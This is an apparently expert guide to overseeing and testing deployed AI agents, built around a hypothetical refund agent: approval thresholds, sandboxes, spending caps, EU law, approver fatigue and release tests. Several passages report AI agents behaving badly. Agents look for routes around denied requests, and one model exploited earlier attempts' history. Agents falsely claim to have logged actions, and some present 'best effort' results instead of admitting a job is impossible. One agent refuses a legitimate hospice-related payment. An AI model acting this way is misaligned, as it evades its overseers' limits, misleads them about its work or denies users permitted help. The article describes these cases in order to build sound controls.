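Careful reviewers can read the same trace and reach different verdicts. In the first experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Three participants noticed that ticket prices varied by day. One might have accepted an average price, but the others wanted the highest price or the weekend price. One of the three also asked the agent for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site and received five of the six. The participant noticed the gap but decided that five was "probably good enough".

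Shared written rules reduce these differences but don't eliminate them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, two researchers used the same codebook to classify participants' messages to the coding agent and agreed 75% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pan and colleagues report almost the same score, 0.64, for three people who sorted agents into business domains. Both tasks involved trained people applying agreed categories to short texts, though neither involved judging an agent's run.

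Disagreement between reviewers can change an agent's measured failure rate more than improvements to the agent do. Suppose that each day, besides its 25 clear failures, the refund agent skips the policy check in 20 runs where the customer happens to be owed the money. A reviewer who insists on the check would count 45 failures, or 9%, while one who looks only at the refund would count 25, or 5%. If the company replaced the first reviewer with the second, the measured failure rate would fall by nearly half even though the agent had not changed.

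### When a user's own check counts as evaluation

Pan and colleagues view human checking more favourably, arguing that teams include people by design and may keep doing so even as the technology improves. Many of the agents in their study only propose an action, which a person then takes. Six of the 20 teams they interviewed restrict their agents to reading data, so the agents can't change anything by themselves. In the survey, 93% of agents served people rather than other software, and about half served the company's own employees.

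This reduces the need for dedicated reviewers. If half of the hypothetical company's runs ended in a suggestion that an employee would read anyway, 10,000 runs would remain, and the company would need 167 reviewers instead of 333. The employee may also know the case better than any dedicated reviewer could. But the employee's check can replace a reviewer's only if it can reveal a failure and the company can find out what the employee decided.

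Users can report a failure only if they can see it. An engineer who applies a suggested fix to a broken server soon learns whether the server works. A salesperson who asks for a summary of a customer's history won't notice that the agent left out a complaint without opening the records. The refund agent's customers are even less likely to reveal a failure, because a customer who receives money in error has no reason to report it.

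Users also need time and a reason to check the agent's work. Several participants told Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that they would not check everyday tasks as thoroughly as they had in the experiment. An employee who must get through 200 suggestions in a morning may accept them all without checking them, and the log will still record 200 approvals.

Finally, the check must leave a record that the company can interpret. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 healthcare professionals who received AI-written drafts of replies to patients. They used 19.4% of the drafts. A clinician can ignore a sound draft and write her own, so the health system could not count failures without knowing why staff rejected drafts. The log was still useful for comparing versions, as use rose from 12% to 20% after changes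 to the AI's instructions. The system also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response, which gave staff more to read.

The 74% in the survey by Pan and colleagues includes experts who examine an agent's work and record a verdict, and it may also include users who glance at an answer and move on.

A company can test how well its users check an agent's suggestions by having a careful reviewer reread some of the ones they accepted. Suppose an agent suggests 500 replies a day to support staff, who reject 15 as wrong and send the other 485. Counting only the rejections gives a failure rate of 3%. If the reviewer finds that 2% of the accepted replies were also wrong, about ten wrong replies reached customers each day, and the agent's failure rate is close to 5%.

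## Choosing which actions need a person's approval first

A company can require an agent to get a person's approval before taking actions that could do serious damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that people approve by reflex when they get too many requests, but that the agent can do irreversible damage if there are too few. The paper proposes having software check every action against rules in a fixed order. Deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules let low-risk ones through, and a person decides on the rest.

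Irreversible actions may be only a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a language model to classify 998,481 tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, and the model judged only 0.8% irreversible. If the hypothetical company's runs made four tool calls each, 0.8% would be 640 calls a day. Checking those at six minutes each would take 64 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for reading every run. But nearly half of the calls in the study came from software engineering, where people can undo most changes, so a company whose agents pay refunds and email customers should expect a higher share.

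### How to sort the actions

The first step is to list every tool call the agent's permissions allow, including calls it has never made. Someone who knows the business then answers four questions about each call.

- How much could one bad call cost? In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a study of the company's coding agent, the scale for harm runs from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.
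- Can the company undo it, and until when? Staff can correct a draft at any time but can't recall an email.
- How much can one call reach? A tool that fetches one order exposes one customer, while a tool that exports the order database exposes all of them.
- How soon would somebody notice? A customer who receives too little complains within days, and one who receives too much may never mention it.

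A person should approve an action first if a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. If the company can undo the mistake, the agent can act first, as long as a person reviews the action while there is still time to undo it. If even the worst mistake would do little harm, automatic checks and human review of a sample of the agent's actions are enough.

| Refund agent's action | Worst likely harm | Can the shop undo it? | When somebody would notice | Treatment |
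|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one order | The agent uses the wrong order | Nothing to undo | At the next step, if software compares the customer's name | Automatic checks and sampling |
| Refund $20 | $20 | Not worth the effort | Perhaps never | Automatic checks and sampling |
| Refund $200 | $200 | Yes, until the evening | The same day, if a reviewer looks | Act, then review before the evening |
| Refund $5,000 | $5,000 | Only if the customer sends it back | When someone checks the accounts | Approve first |
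| Change the bank account that receives a customer's refunds | A thief receives this refund and later ones | The account, but not the money | When the customer asks where the money is | Approve first |

The $200 refund is reversible only because the shop chose to have its payment system hold refunds of this size until six in the evening. A reviewer can cancel the refund before then. The customer gets an immediate answer, but the shop occasionally has to send an awkward email taking it back.

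These classes need exceptions. In the experiment behind *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote standing permission rules for an agent did not always make the same decision about actions with the same type of consequence. A $20 refund is trivial, but a tenth $20 refund to the same customer in a week probably isn't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes a similar point about approvals, which is that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. The sorting rules therefore need to use running totals as well as the size of each payment.

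### How many approvals each threshold creates

Suppose 400 of the refund agent's 500 daily runs end in a refund, and the refunds total $30,000. Most are small, but a few large ones account for much of the money.

| Refunds that need approval | Approvals a day | Hours at six minutes each | Share of the money covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 40 | 100% |
| Above $20 | 240 | 24 | 93% |
| Above $50 | 120 | 12 | 80% |
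| Above $100 | 50 | 5 | 63% |
| Above $500 | 10 | 1 | 37% |
| Above $1,000 | 2 | 0.2 | 17% |

Raising the threshold from $20 to $100 removes 190 of the 240 approvals, and people still look at nearly two-thirds of the money.

A company can estimate how large a refund must be for approval to be worthwhile. Let *c* be the cost of one check, *f* the share of refunds that are wrong, and *d* the share of wrong refunds that approvers catch. Checking a refund of *A* dollars prevents an average loss of *A* × *f* × *d*, so the check is worthwhile when *A* is greater than *c* / (*f* × *d*). If staff time costs $30 an hour, a six-minute check costs $3. If 5% of refunds are wrong and approvers catch all of those, the break-even refund is $60. If they catch only half, it is $120. The formula assumes that a wrong refund loses the full amount and that large refunds are wrong as often as small ones. If fraudsters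 target expensive orders, large refunds will be wrong more often, and checking them will be worth more than the formula implies.

The shop in this example has people check every refund above $100. They review the 40 refunds between $100 and $500 before the evening, while the 10 above $500 wait for their approval. If customers also make five requests a day to change their bank details, which need approval too, there are 15 approvals and 40 same-day reviews, or five and a half hours of work. One reviewer with six productive hours can just manage this. If all 40 of the company's agents created as much work, the company would need 37 reviewers.

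A payment threshold also doesn't catch refunds that the agent wrongly refuses, because the 100 runs that end without a refund never reach an approver. People have to read some of the refusals as well.

### Limits that reduce the need for approval

A company can avoid many approvals by making dangerous actions impossible. An agent with read-only access can look up an order but can't change it, so the remaining risks are that it exposes data or gives a wrong answer.

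A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits a program to certain files and network addresses. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, sandboxing its coding agent cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic favours such fixed limits over relying on permission prompts alone. The company has also had to revise its designs after failures, some of which involved network routes it had deliberately left open. Even a sandbox that works well doesn't prevent an agent that can email customers from sending them the wrong data.

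Spending caps limit the damage from many small mistakes. The refund agent's payments of $100 or less total $11,000 on an ordinary day. A daily cap of $15,000 on these payments would rarely interfere with normal work, but it would stop a malfunctioning agent that started refunding every order. A second cap, on each customer's monthly total, would catch someone who requests ten $20 refunds. The payment system should enforce both caps, because staff may not react in time. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 21% of surveyed companies could not stop runaway agent spending in real time. That figure covers the cost of running agents, but companies that can't stop that spending may also struggle to stop a stream of refunds.

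A restricted interface gives the agent a narrower tool. A general payment tool accepts any amount and any card number, whereas a "refund this order" tool could accept only an order number. Ordinary software would then look up the price and the original card, and reject any order delivered more than 30 days ago. The agent then couldn't pay the wrong person or refund the 45-day-old kettle, but it could still misjudge whether a photo shows a crack.

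Developers can limit an agent's actions without scripting its whole job. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the ride-hailing company Lyft sends fraud and safety cases to people but does not prescribe every step its support agents take. An engineer there told Lorica that heavily scripted agents can't handle situations their developers didn't foresee.

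An agent may also look for a way around a limit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents try other routes after someone denies a request, and the software practitioners interviewed for it had seen agents do more than asked while staying within their permissions. A refund agent that can't pay $300 might issue three $100 store credits instead. The caps should therefore count credits, vouchers and replacement goods as well as payments.

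### Different controls for different agents

Gartner (2026) argued in May that companies make a mistake when they apply the same controls to every agent. Strict controls on simple agents slow delivery and lead staff to build their own agents without permission, while loose controls on autonomous agents expose the company to security and compliance failures.

Gartner sorts agents into four levels. Agents that only read data need light controls, such as limited access and usage logs. Agents that give advice also need accuracy tests, and their users need training in how far to rely on them. Agents that act with approval need audit trails and a procedure for incidents. Autonomous agents need continuous monitoring, a fast way to reverse their actions, a named owner and a "circuit breaker" that halts them when a measure passes a set limit.

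This is sensible advice, but the levels describe whole agents, and one agent can fit two levels. The refund agent can pay $20 on its own but needs approval to pay $5,000. If the company required approval for every action the agent takes, people would get hundreds of requests a day about refunds too small to matter.

Gartner also predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they discover only after an incident. It does not explain how it reached the figure. "Demote" also covers mild changes, such as adding an approval step for large refunds after a week of problems, which is probably a good decision, so the forecast could come true even if most agents stayed in use.

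Some evidence suggests that companies have become more cautious. In August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 140 people about production changes, meaning changes to software already in live use. Among respondents at organisations with autonomous agents, 32% allowed some of these changes on automated evaluation results alone, and another 24% were building towards it within a year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The combined share was 56%, down from 75% in July. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

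Few companies rewrite their approval rules in a month, so part of the change probably comes from differences in who answered. VentureBeat surveyed different people each time, and both groups were self-selected readers and panel members. The August group included more people with the final say on AI purchases (53%, up from 44%), but the total also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. An earlier round of the survey, which Machine Learning Times republished, put the share at two-thirds. The August base was about 118 respondents, and even in a random sample of that size, chance could move the result by nine points either way. The survey does not establish why attitudes changed.

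Respondents had reason to be cautious. Among those whose organisations test before deployment, 61% said that an agent or other language-model feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers saw within the past year.

### What EU law requires

The law will require human oversight of some agents. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, and the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) gives an agent that sifts CVs as an example. A refund agent probably falls outside this category, but one of the company's other 39 agents might fall within it.

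Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop it safely. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article does not require a person to approve every action, though for some uses of remote biometric identification two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

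Article 26 of the Act requires companies that use high-risk systems, called deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

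An approval step doesn't exempt a company from the rules for high-risk systems, which themselves require human oversight. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A system already in use before its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A company that plans to replace the model behind a CV-screening agent in 2028 should find out beforehand whether that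 counts as a significant change.

### How approval fails

People approve bad actions when they stop reading the requests, or when the requests don't contain enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of agents damaging files and found both problems. User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the user approved a request that showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

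Anthropic measured how often people miss an obviously dangerous request. An outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% caught it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. A language model that Anthropic built to screen commands blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

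Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it published these results to explain why it was making the automatic screen its default. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, and it suggests dividing the refund agent's 55 daily checks between two people. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the break-even refund in the earlier formula would rise from $120 to $441. Copying the automatic screen would not be enough for the company running the refund agent, because a refund that breaks a policy looks much less alarming than a command that deletes a database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

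Asking for approval less often doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the experiment on standing permission rules, participants who had such rules saw fewer requests for actions that went beyond the task than people using the other designs, but they approved more of those they saw. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead. Repeated approvals also don't prove that an agent should have more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that practitioners clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. Software that learned from their past decisions would therefore learn partly from approvals given without careful review.

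People seem to engage more with one large decision than with many small ones. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Some of the difference must reflect taste, since a person can dislike a safe plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step requests with one decision about a plan. The refund agent could likewise send one request that covers the order, the policy and the payment.

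*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an approval request describe the action plainly, indicate how reversible it is, give the agent's reasons, and include buttons to approve, reject or modify the action. If nobody responds, the agent should pause. For a $5,000 refund, the screen should first show the order, the delivery date, the photo and the customer's earlier refunds, all taken directly from the shop's records. The agent's reasons should come after these because they can make a mistake look sensible. For a change of bank details, the approver should call the customer on a number that was on file before the change was requested.

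After a person approves an action, the payment system must carry out exactly that action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user saw. Software can prevent this by tying each approval to one order, amount and account.

### Testing the approvers

Approval times are the easiest warning sign that people are approving requests without reading them. If a request contains a photo, an order history and a policy rule, a person who approves it in three seconds has not read it. A company can track the share of decisions made faster than anyone could read the request, and check whether that share grows during a shift. A long approval time is weaker evidence that the person did read the request, since they may have been doing something else.

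A company can also use the rejection rate to check how many of the agent's failures approvers catch, if it has a separate estimate of how often the agent fails. At a 5% failure rate, 1,000 refund requests contain about 50 bad ones. If approvers rejected 10 requests, they caught at most a fifth of the bad ones.

The most direct way to test approvers is to insert requests that the company knows are bad, as Anthropic's study did. These requests should cover several kinds of mistakes, and the payment system must refuse to carry them out even if someone approves them. If the company inserts one a day for 20 working days and approvers catch 12, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. If the test continues for three months and approvers still catch 60%, the range narrows to between 47% and 71%.

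If approvers catch few of the planted requests, the company can first try making approval requests clearer and shifts shorter. If approvers still catch few of the bank-detail changes, the company should remove that tool from the agent and have an employee make them.

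## Defining failure and testing an agent before release

Approval steps cover only the actions that a person reviews before the agent takes them. The refund agent pays refunds of $100 or less without approval, and these make up 350 of its 400 daily refunds, so the company needs evidence before release that the agent handles them correctly. A release test can provide some of that evidence by giving each new agent or version a fixed set of tasks that it must pass before going live.

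*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products and found that only three had a structured test set with automated scoring. Seven had no explicit criteria for judging their product's output. Seventeen (63%) had low confidence that a change to the model or its instructions made the product better, and two had no confidence at all. At 19 of the companies, developers did the testing as a side task. All 27 had ties to a startup accelerator, so larger firms may do better.

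### Reading traces before writing criteria

*AI Evals*, a guide on hamel.dev by two people who teach a paid course on the subject, recommends that teams start by reading traces rather than by listing everything a good agent should do. Reviewers who work through a checklist can overlook problems that aren't on it, and people change their minds about what is acceptable as they read. For example, a refund agent might pass difficult cases to a person as the policy requires, and a reviewer might have to read several of these conversations to notice how much the handover annoys customers.

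The guide calls this process error analysis. Someone who knows the job, such as the shop's refunds manager, reads traces and writes a free-form note about anything that looks wrong. The note should cover the first mistake in the run, because later ones often follow from it. An agent that looks up the wrong order will also get the price, delivery date and refund wrong. The manager also notes problems that aren't the model's fault, such as a missing tracking link when the agent has no tool to fetch one. Working out the causes can wait until the team has decided which problems to fix.

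After the manager has read at least 30 traces alone, a language model can search the rest for similar failures, and the manager accepts or rejects each suggestion. Starting the search earlier could bias the manager towards the failures the model finds. The manager stops reading when new traces no longer reveal new kinds of failure. hamel.dev suggests reading at least 100 traces, which would take at least ten hours at six minutes each.

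The manager should vary these traces by including large refunds, refusals, long conversations and runs that led to complaints. A random sample of 100 from an agent that fails 5% of the time would contain only about five failures, too few to show the different types. The varied batch will have a much higher share of failures than ordinary work, so it can't be used to estimate the agent's failure rate.

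A new agent has no live traces, so the team has to supply the test requests. Old support tickets are a good source. The team can also create requests by combining features such as the reason for the return, the age of the order and whether there is a photo. hamel.dev recommends writing 20 combinations by hand, having a language model add more, and then turning each combination into a customer message in a separate step, which makes the wording less repetitive. Invented requests can expose a failure but can't show how common it is.

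The guide recommends that most small and medium-sized companies give one expert the final say on quality. This keeps the failure rate from changing with the reviewer, but it also builds the expert's blind spots into the company's standard. A second person could judge some of the same traces independently. Where the two disagree, they can rewrite the rule that caused the disagreement and judge the affected traces again.

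### From notes to pass or fail criteria

The manager then groups similar notes into failure types and counts them. A language model can suggest groups, but it may put "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together as login problems, even though they need different fixes.

Some failures need only a quick fix. If nobody told the agent that refunds for gift-card purchases go back to the gift card, the team should add that instruction before building an elaborate test for it. The remaining types become criteria. Suppose the manager found a failure in 24 of 100 varied traces:

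| Failure type | Traces | Example of a note | The run passes if | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund not owed | 7 | "Arrived 45 days ago, paid anyway" | The agent pays only for orders delivered within 30 days and, above $50, only with a photo of the damage | Order database, photo, payment ledger |
| Wrong refusal | 5 | "Day 29, still inside the window" | The agent refuses only what the policy rules out | Order database, policy |
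| Skipped policy check | 4 | "Right answer, never fetched the policy" | The agent fetches the current policy before it pays or refuses | Trace |
| False statement | 4 | "Says the money has gone, but there's no payment" | Every statement about the order, policy or payment matches the records | Reply, trace, payment ledger |
| Wrong payment | 3 | "Refunded the whole tea set for one broken cup" | The ledger shows one payment, for the amount owed, to the original card | Payment ledger |
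| No decision | 1 | "Very polite, never resolved it" | The run ends in a refund, a refusal with a reason, or a handover to a person | Reply, trace |

A run passes only if it meets all six criteria. Reviewers mark each criterion as met or not met, where many companies would use a rating from 1 to 5. According to a guide on hamel.dev, reviewers who use such ratings disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, choose the middle to avoid a decision, and need larger samples to detect a change. An average rating is also hard to act on, because a rise from 3.2 to 3.7 doesn't show what improved for customers. The guide bases this advice on its authors' experience with clients and students and doesn't cite an experiment that compares the two methods.

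A single pass-or-fail verdict loses information. Anthropic recommends partial credit, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Judging each criterion separately preserves most of this information. The run with the unfinished refund still counts as a failure, but the company can see which criteria it met.

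A $5 overpayment and a $5,000 one also get the same verdict. The company can handle this by deciding which failures should block a release and which it can tolerate at a low rate. It should set these limits before it sees the results, so that pressure to launch on time doesn't influence them.

### Checking what changed as well as what the agent wrote

During a test, the agent works with a copy of the order database and a payment system that moves no real money. When the agent finishes, software checks the ledger for one payment of $80 to the original card. "Your $80 is on its way" and "We've refunded your card" are both good replies, and a test that required the exact wording of one would fail the other.

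Overly strict marking can make a good agent look bad. An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher found several faults in the test, such as marking 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the faults and ran the model in a less restrictive harness.

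The same model failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the customer, but an airline might still want to count it as a failure. The company that deploys the agent has to decide whether such a solution counts as a failure, and should record the decision in its criteria.

Checking the ledger alone isn't enough when the correct result is no change. The ledger stays empty if the agent correctly refuses the request about the 45-day-old kettle, but also if it crashes on the customer's first message, so the test must also check that the agent refused and gave the right reason. Checking whether the agent followed policy and whether its reply was true also requires the trace. Software can check most of these points, and a model judge can assess those that depend on meaning.

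### Building the release test

Each task in the release test needs a starting state, a customer's message and the criteria that apply. Anthropic also recommends a reference solution, a known result that passes every check. This proves that the task is possible and that the checks accept a correct answer. The team should also run each check on a known failure, such as a payment to the wrong card, to make sure the check rejects it. If a strong agent attempts a task many times and always fails, the task is probably broken.

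Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough early on, when each change to an agent tends to have a large effect. According to hamel.dev, these sets often grow to 100 or more tasks, covering the main kinds of work, known edge cases and past bugs.

The tasks should include refunds that customers are owed as well as ones they aren't. If every task called for a refusal, an agent could get a perfect score by refusing everyone. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested whether its chatbot searched the web at the right times. The test needed some questions that required a search and others that the chatbot should answer without one.

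Refund conversations often take several messages, so a second language model can play the customer. Testers might instruct it to insist that the kettle came last week, when the delivery date in the database is 45 days ago.

Every attempt should start from a fresh copy of the data. In some of its tests, Anthropic saw its model gain an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier attempts. In the refund test, a payment left over from one attempt could make the next attempt look like a double refund.

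The two guides give different advice about when to write tests. Anthropic recommends writing them before the agent can do the task, so that the team has to agree on what success means. hamel.dev generally advises against this, because nobody can predict how a language model will fail, and teams waste effort on imagined problems. It makes an exception for rules that are already clear. The shop's 30-day limit is such a rule, so the team can test it from the first day. The team probably wouldn't think to test a refund for one broken cup from a tea set until someone read a trace in which the agent got it wrong.

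### Why each task needs several attempts

An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. If it passes a single attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it passes all *k* attempts with probability *p*ᵏ. An agent that passes 95% of attempts therefore passes eight in a row only 66% of the time.

| Chance of passing one attempt | All of three | All of eight |
|---|---|---|
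| 80% | 51% | 17% |
| 90% | 73% | 43% |
| 95% | 86% | 66% |
| 99% | 97% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Anthropic calls this measure pass^k and recommends it for agents that must be consistent, such as those that serve customers. The similarly named pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. An agent that passes half its attempts has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. That may be good enough for a programmer who can run eight attempts and keep one that works, but not for a customer who gets only one decision about a refund.

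Repeated attempts also show whether an agent fails at random or on the same tasks each time. Suppose one agent has a 5% chance of failing each attempt at any task, while another always passes 95 of the 100 tasks and always fails the other five. Both would score about 95% on one attempt at each task. Over eight attempts at each task, the first agent would pass about 66 tasks every time, and the second would pass 95. The second agent may just lack an instruction about five kinds of request, which is usually easier to fix than random failures.

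An agent that fails a task one time in twenty will complete eight attempts without a failure about two-thirds of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 59 attempts. The company can reserve that many for the few tasks where a failure would be most expensive.

Chance also affects the total score. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the erratic agent would usually score between 91% and 99%, so a new version that scored two points lower might be no worse. With eight attempts at each task, it would usually score between about 93.5% and 96.5%.

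### Testing new abilities and old ones separately

A test of a new ability should start with a low pass rate, so that the team has something to improve. If the shop wants its agent to handle partial refunds for bundles, it might write 30 such tasks and find that the agent passes 20%. A regression test checks that the agent can still do what it did before, and its pass rate should stay close to 100%. Anthropic recommends moving new-ability tasks to the regression test once the agent passes them reliably.

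Averaging the results can hide a serious decline on some tasks. Suppose the agent passes 99 of 100 old tasks and 6 of 30 bundle tasks, or 81% overall. A new version passes 93 old tasks and 18 bundle tasks, or 85% overall, but it fails seven old tasks instead of one. If the old tasks represent the shop's ordinary refunds, releasing this version would harm far more customers than it helped.

Regression tests are also useful when a vendor offers a new model. Anthropic reports that teams with tests can switch in days, while others face weeks of manual checking. Anthropic sells models and benefits when customers upgrade quickly, but companies also need these tests when a vendor is about to retire the model they use.

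### AlphaEval: from company requirements to tasks

Lu and colleagues built a benchmark from the work of seven companies. Published in April 2026, it has 94 tasks in six fields, from procurement to clinical research. They chose partner companies with real work to test, then spent about a month with each one learning what it needed. They put each task into a standard package with a description, input files and a scoring script, and revised the tasks with the company three or four times.

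The month of meetings was necessary because companies left out requirements that seemed obvious to them. One partner in clinical research asked for a tool to convert Word documents into a structured data format. The meetings revealed that the agent would also have to work out the phases of a trial, the rules that trigger each patient visit, the form fields these affect, and the limits on valid entries. At a month per agent, one team would need more than three years to cover the hypothetical company's 40 agents, so it should start with those that can do the most harm.

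Lu and colleagues then tested six models in four commercial agent products. They ran 14 of the 24 possible combinations and scored each out of 100:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.4 | 53.5 | 61.3 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.5 | 47.6 | 54.9 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.8 | – | 49.9 | – |
| GLM-5 | 48.7 | 49.9 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.9 | 43.1 | – | – |
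| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.9 | – | – | – |

The same model, GPT-5.2, scored 15 points higher in GitHub Copilot than in Claude Code, so a company should test the complete agent it plans to release. The models date from early 2026, and current ones would probably score higher. The scores are averages that include partial credit, so a score of 64.4 does not mean a company would accept 64% of the work.

The top of the ranking is less certain than the paper suggests. The researchers ran the best combination three times and reported a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 points either way, but that figure is the standard deviation of the three runs. The usual calculation gives an interval of about 4.5 points either way, wide enough to include Opus 4.6's scores in Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Opus 4.6 was also the model judge, so it graded some of its own work. Self-grading can't explain its whole lead, because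 it also did best in procurement, where software checked the main results.

Results varied even more by field. No combination scored above 39 in human resources, where the agent typically had to choose candidates to interview. In one task it picked six from 24 résumés, and the scoring script compared its choice with the company's real shortlist. Two good recruiters might choose different candidates, so a low score may partly reflect the shortlist rather than the agent's ability. This would be a poor test task by Anthropic's standard, which is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict.

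In the procurement tasks, when no combination of parts could meet the requirements, most agents presented a "best effort" solution instead of reporting that the job was impossible. Other companies should test for this failure. A release test for the refund agent, for example, should include requests it can't fulfil, such as a refund to a card the customer has since cancelled.

### Human-on-the-Bridge: reusing experts' knowledge

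Even with good tasks, someone has to judge hundreds of attempts for every new version. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes that experts write reusable test material instead of reviewing each run. They write traps, which are situations where an agent is likely to fail, such as a user who applies emotional pressure. They also write scoring guides for several model judges, each assessing a different quality, such as safety or task success, as well as audit rules that software can check against the trace and instructions for what to do when the testing system itself fails. A language model then plays the user and works the traps into a long conversation.

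The study, published in June 2026, tested agents for code generation, financial advice and medical triage. Each configuration combined one field, one agent and one testing model. Bousetouane planned 50 configurations and completed 47. Each completed configuration had ten runs of 50 agent turns, for 470 runs and 23,500 turns in all. Most combinations appeared only once, so the study provides little evidence about which agent is best.

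Its most convincing findings come from comparing agents' words with their traces. In one evaluation, a coding agent used phrases such as "I've logged" on 8 of 50 turns without making a matching tool call. The flagged phrases included "I'll verify", which is a promise rather than a false report, so a stricter count might be lower. A financial agent had to log every substantive client discussion. It had such discussions on 40 turns but called the logging tool only 10 times. Another financial agent resisted manipulation well but never completed a legitimate payment request related to hospice care. Bousetouane presents these as examples and does not give the rate of such failures across all 23,500 turns.

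The model judges' scores are harder to interpret. The median was 7.8 out of 10 with the smallest testing model and 6.3 with the largest. Bousetouane concludes that larger models score more strictly, but the testing model also played the user, so larger models may have created harder conversations.

Bousetouane did not compare the scores with human experts' verdicts. Nor did the study include a test without the expert-written material, so it can't show how many failures that material helped to find. It also didn't measure the cost of human review, and instead gives a formula for the number of runs after which the method becomes cheaper:

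*N* = *C*c / (*C*h − *C*e − *r* × *C*r)

Here *C*c is the cost of writing the material, *C*h the cost of a person reviewing one run, *C*e the cost of an automated run, *r* the share of runs that still need a person, and *C*r the cost of reviewing one of those. Suppose the refund team spends 80 hours on the material at $30 an hour, an automated run costs $0.50, and each human review costs $3. If 5% of runs still need a person, the method becomes cheaper after about 1,020 runs. A release test with eight attempts at 100 tasks has 800 runs, so the company would recover the cost of the material during its second release test. The formula assumes that the automated verdicts are as good as the reviewers', but the study doesn't compare them.

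Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, which makes the testing software used in the study, and ProofAI LLC supported the research. This is a reason to trust the traces, which other people can check, more than the claims about savings.

### Why a pass is not enough

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* reports a June 2026 survey of 157 organisations. In the previous year, half of them had released an agent or other language-model feature that passed their internal tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. Among organisations that ran tests, the share was about 54%. When asked what most reduced their trust in automated tests, 29% said that the results matched real outcomes poorly, which was the most common answer.

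These figures don't mean that most passes are wrong. If a company made 20 releases a year, and each had a 5% chance of causing a failure that customers saw, the company would have a 64% chance of at least one such failure during the year.

Some failures are too rare for a test of ordinary size to catch. The refund agent completes 500 runs a day, so a failure that happens once in 2,000 runs would reach a customer about every four days. A release test of 800 attempts would miss this failure two times out of three, even if it used the same mix of requests as live work.

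Real customers also behave differently from those in the test. A language model playing a customer may put the order number, the problem and the request in one message, while a real customer may send "hi", then a blurry photo, then "the other one is fine tho". hamel.dev describes chatbots that had trouble when people split their thoughts across many short text messages. A test built from old tickets will include some of this behavior, but customers who learn that they are dealing with an AI agent may start making requests they would never have made to a person.

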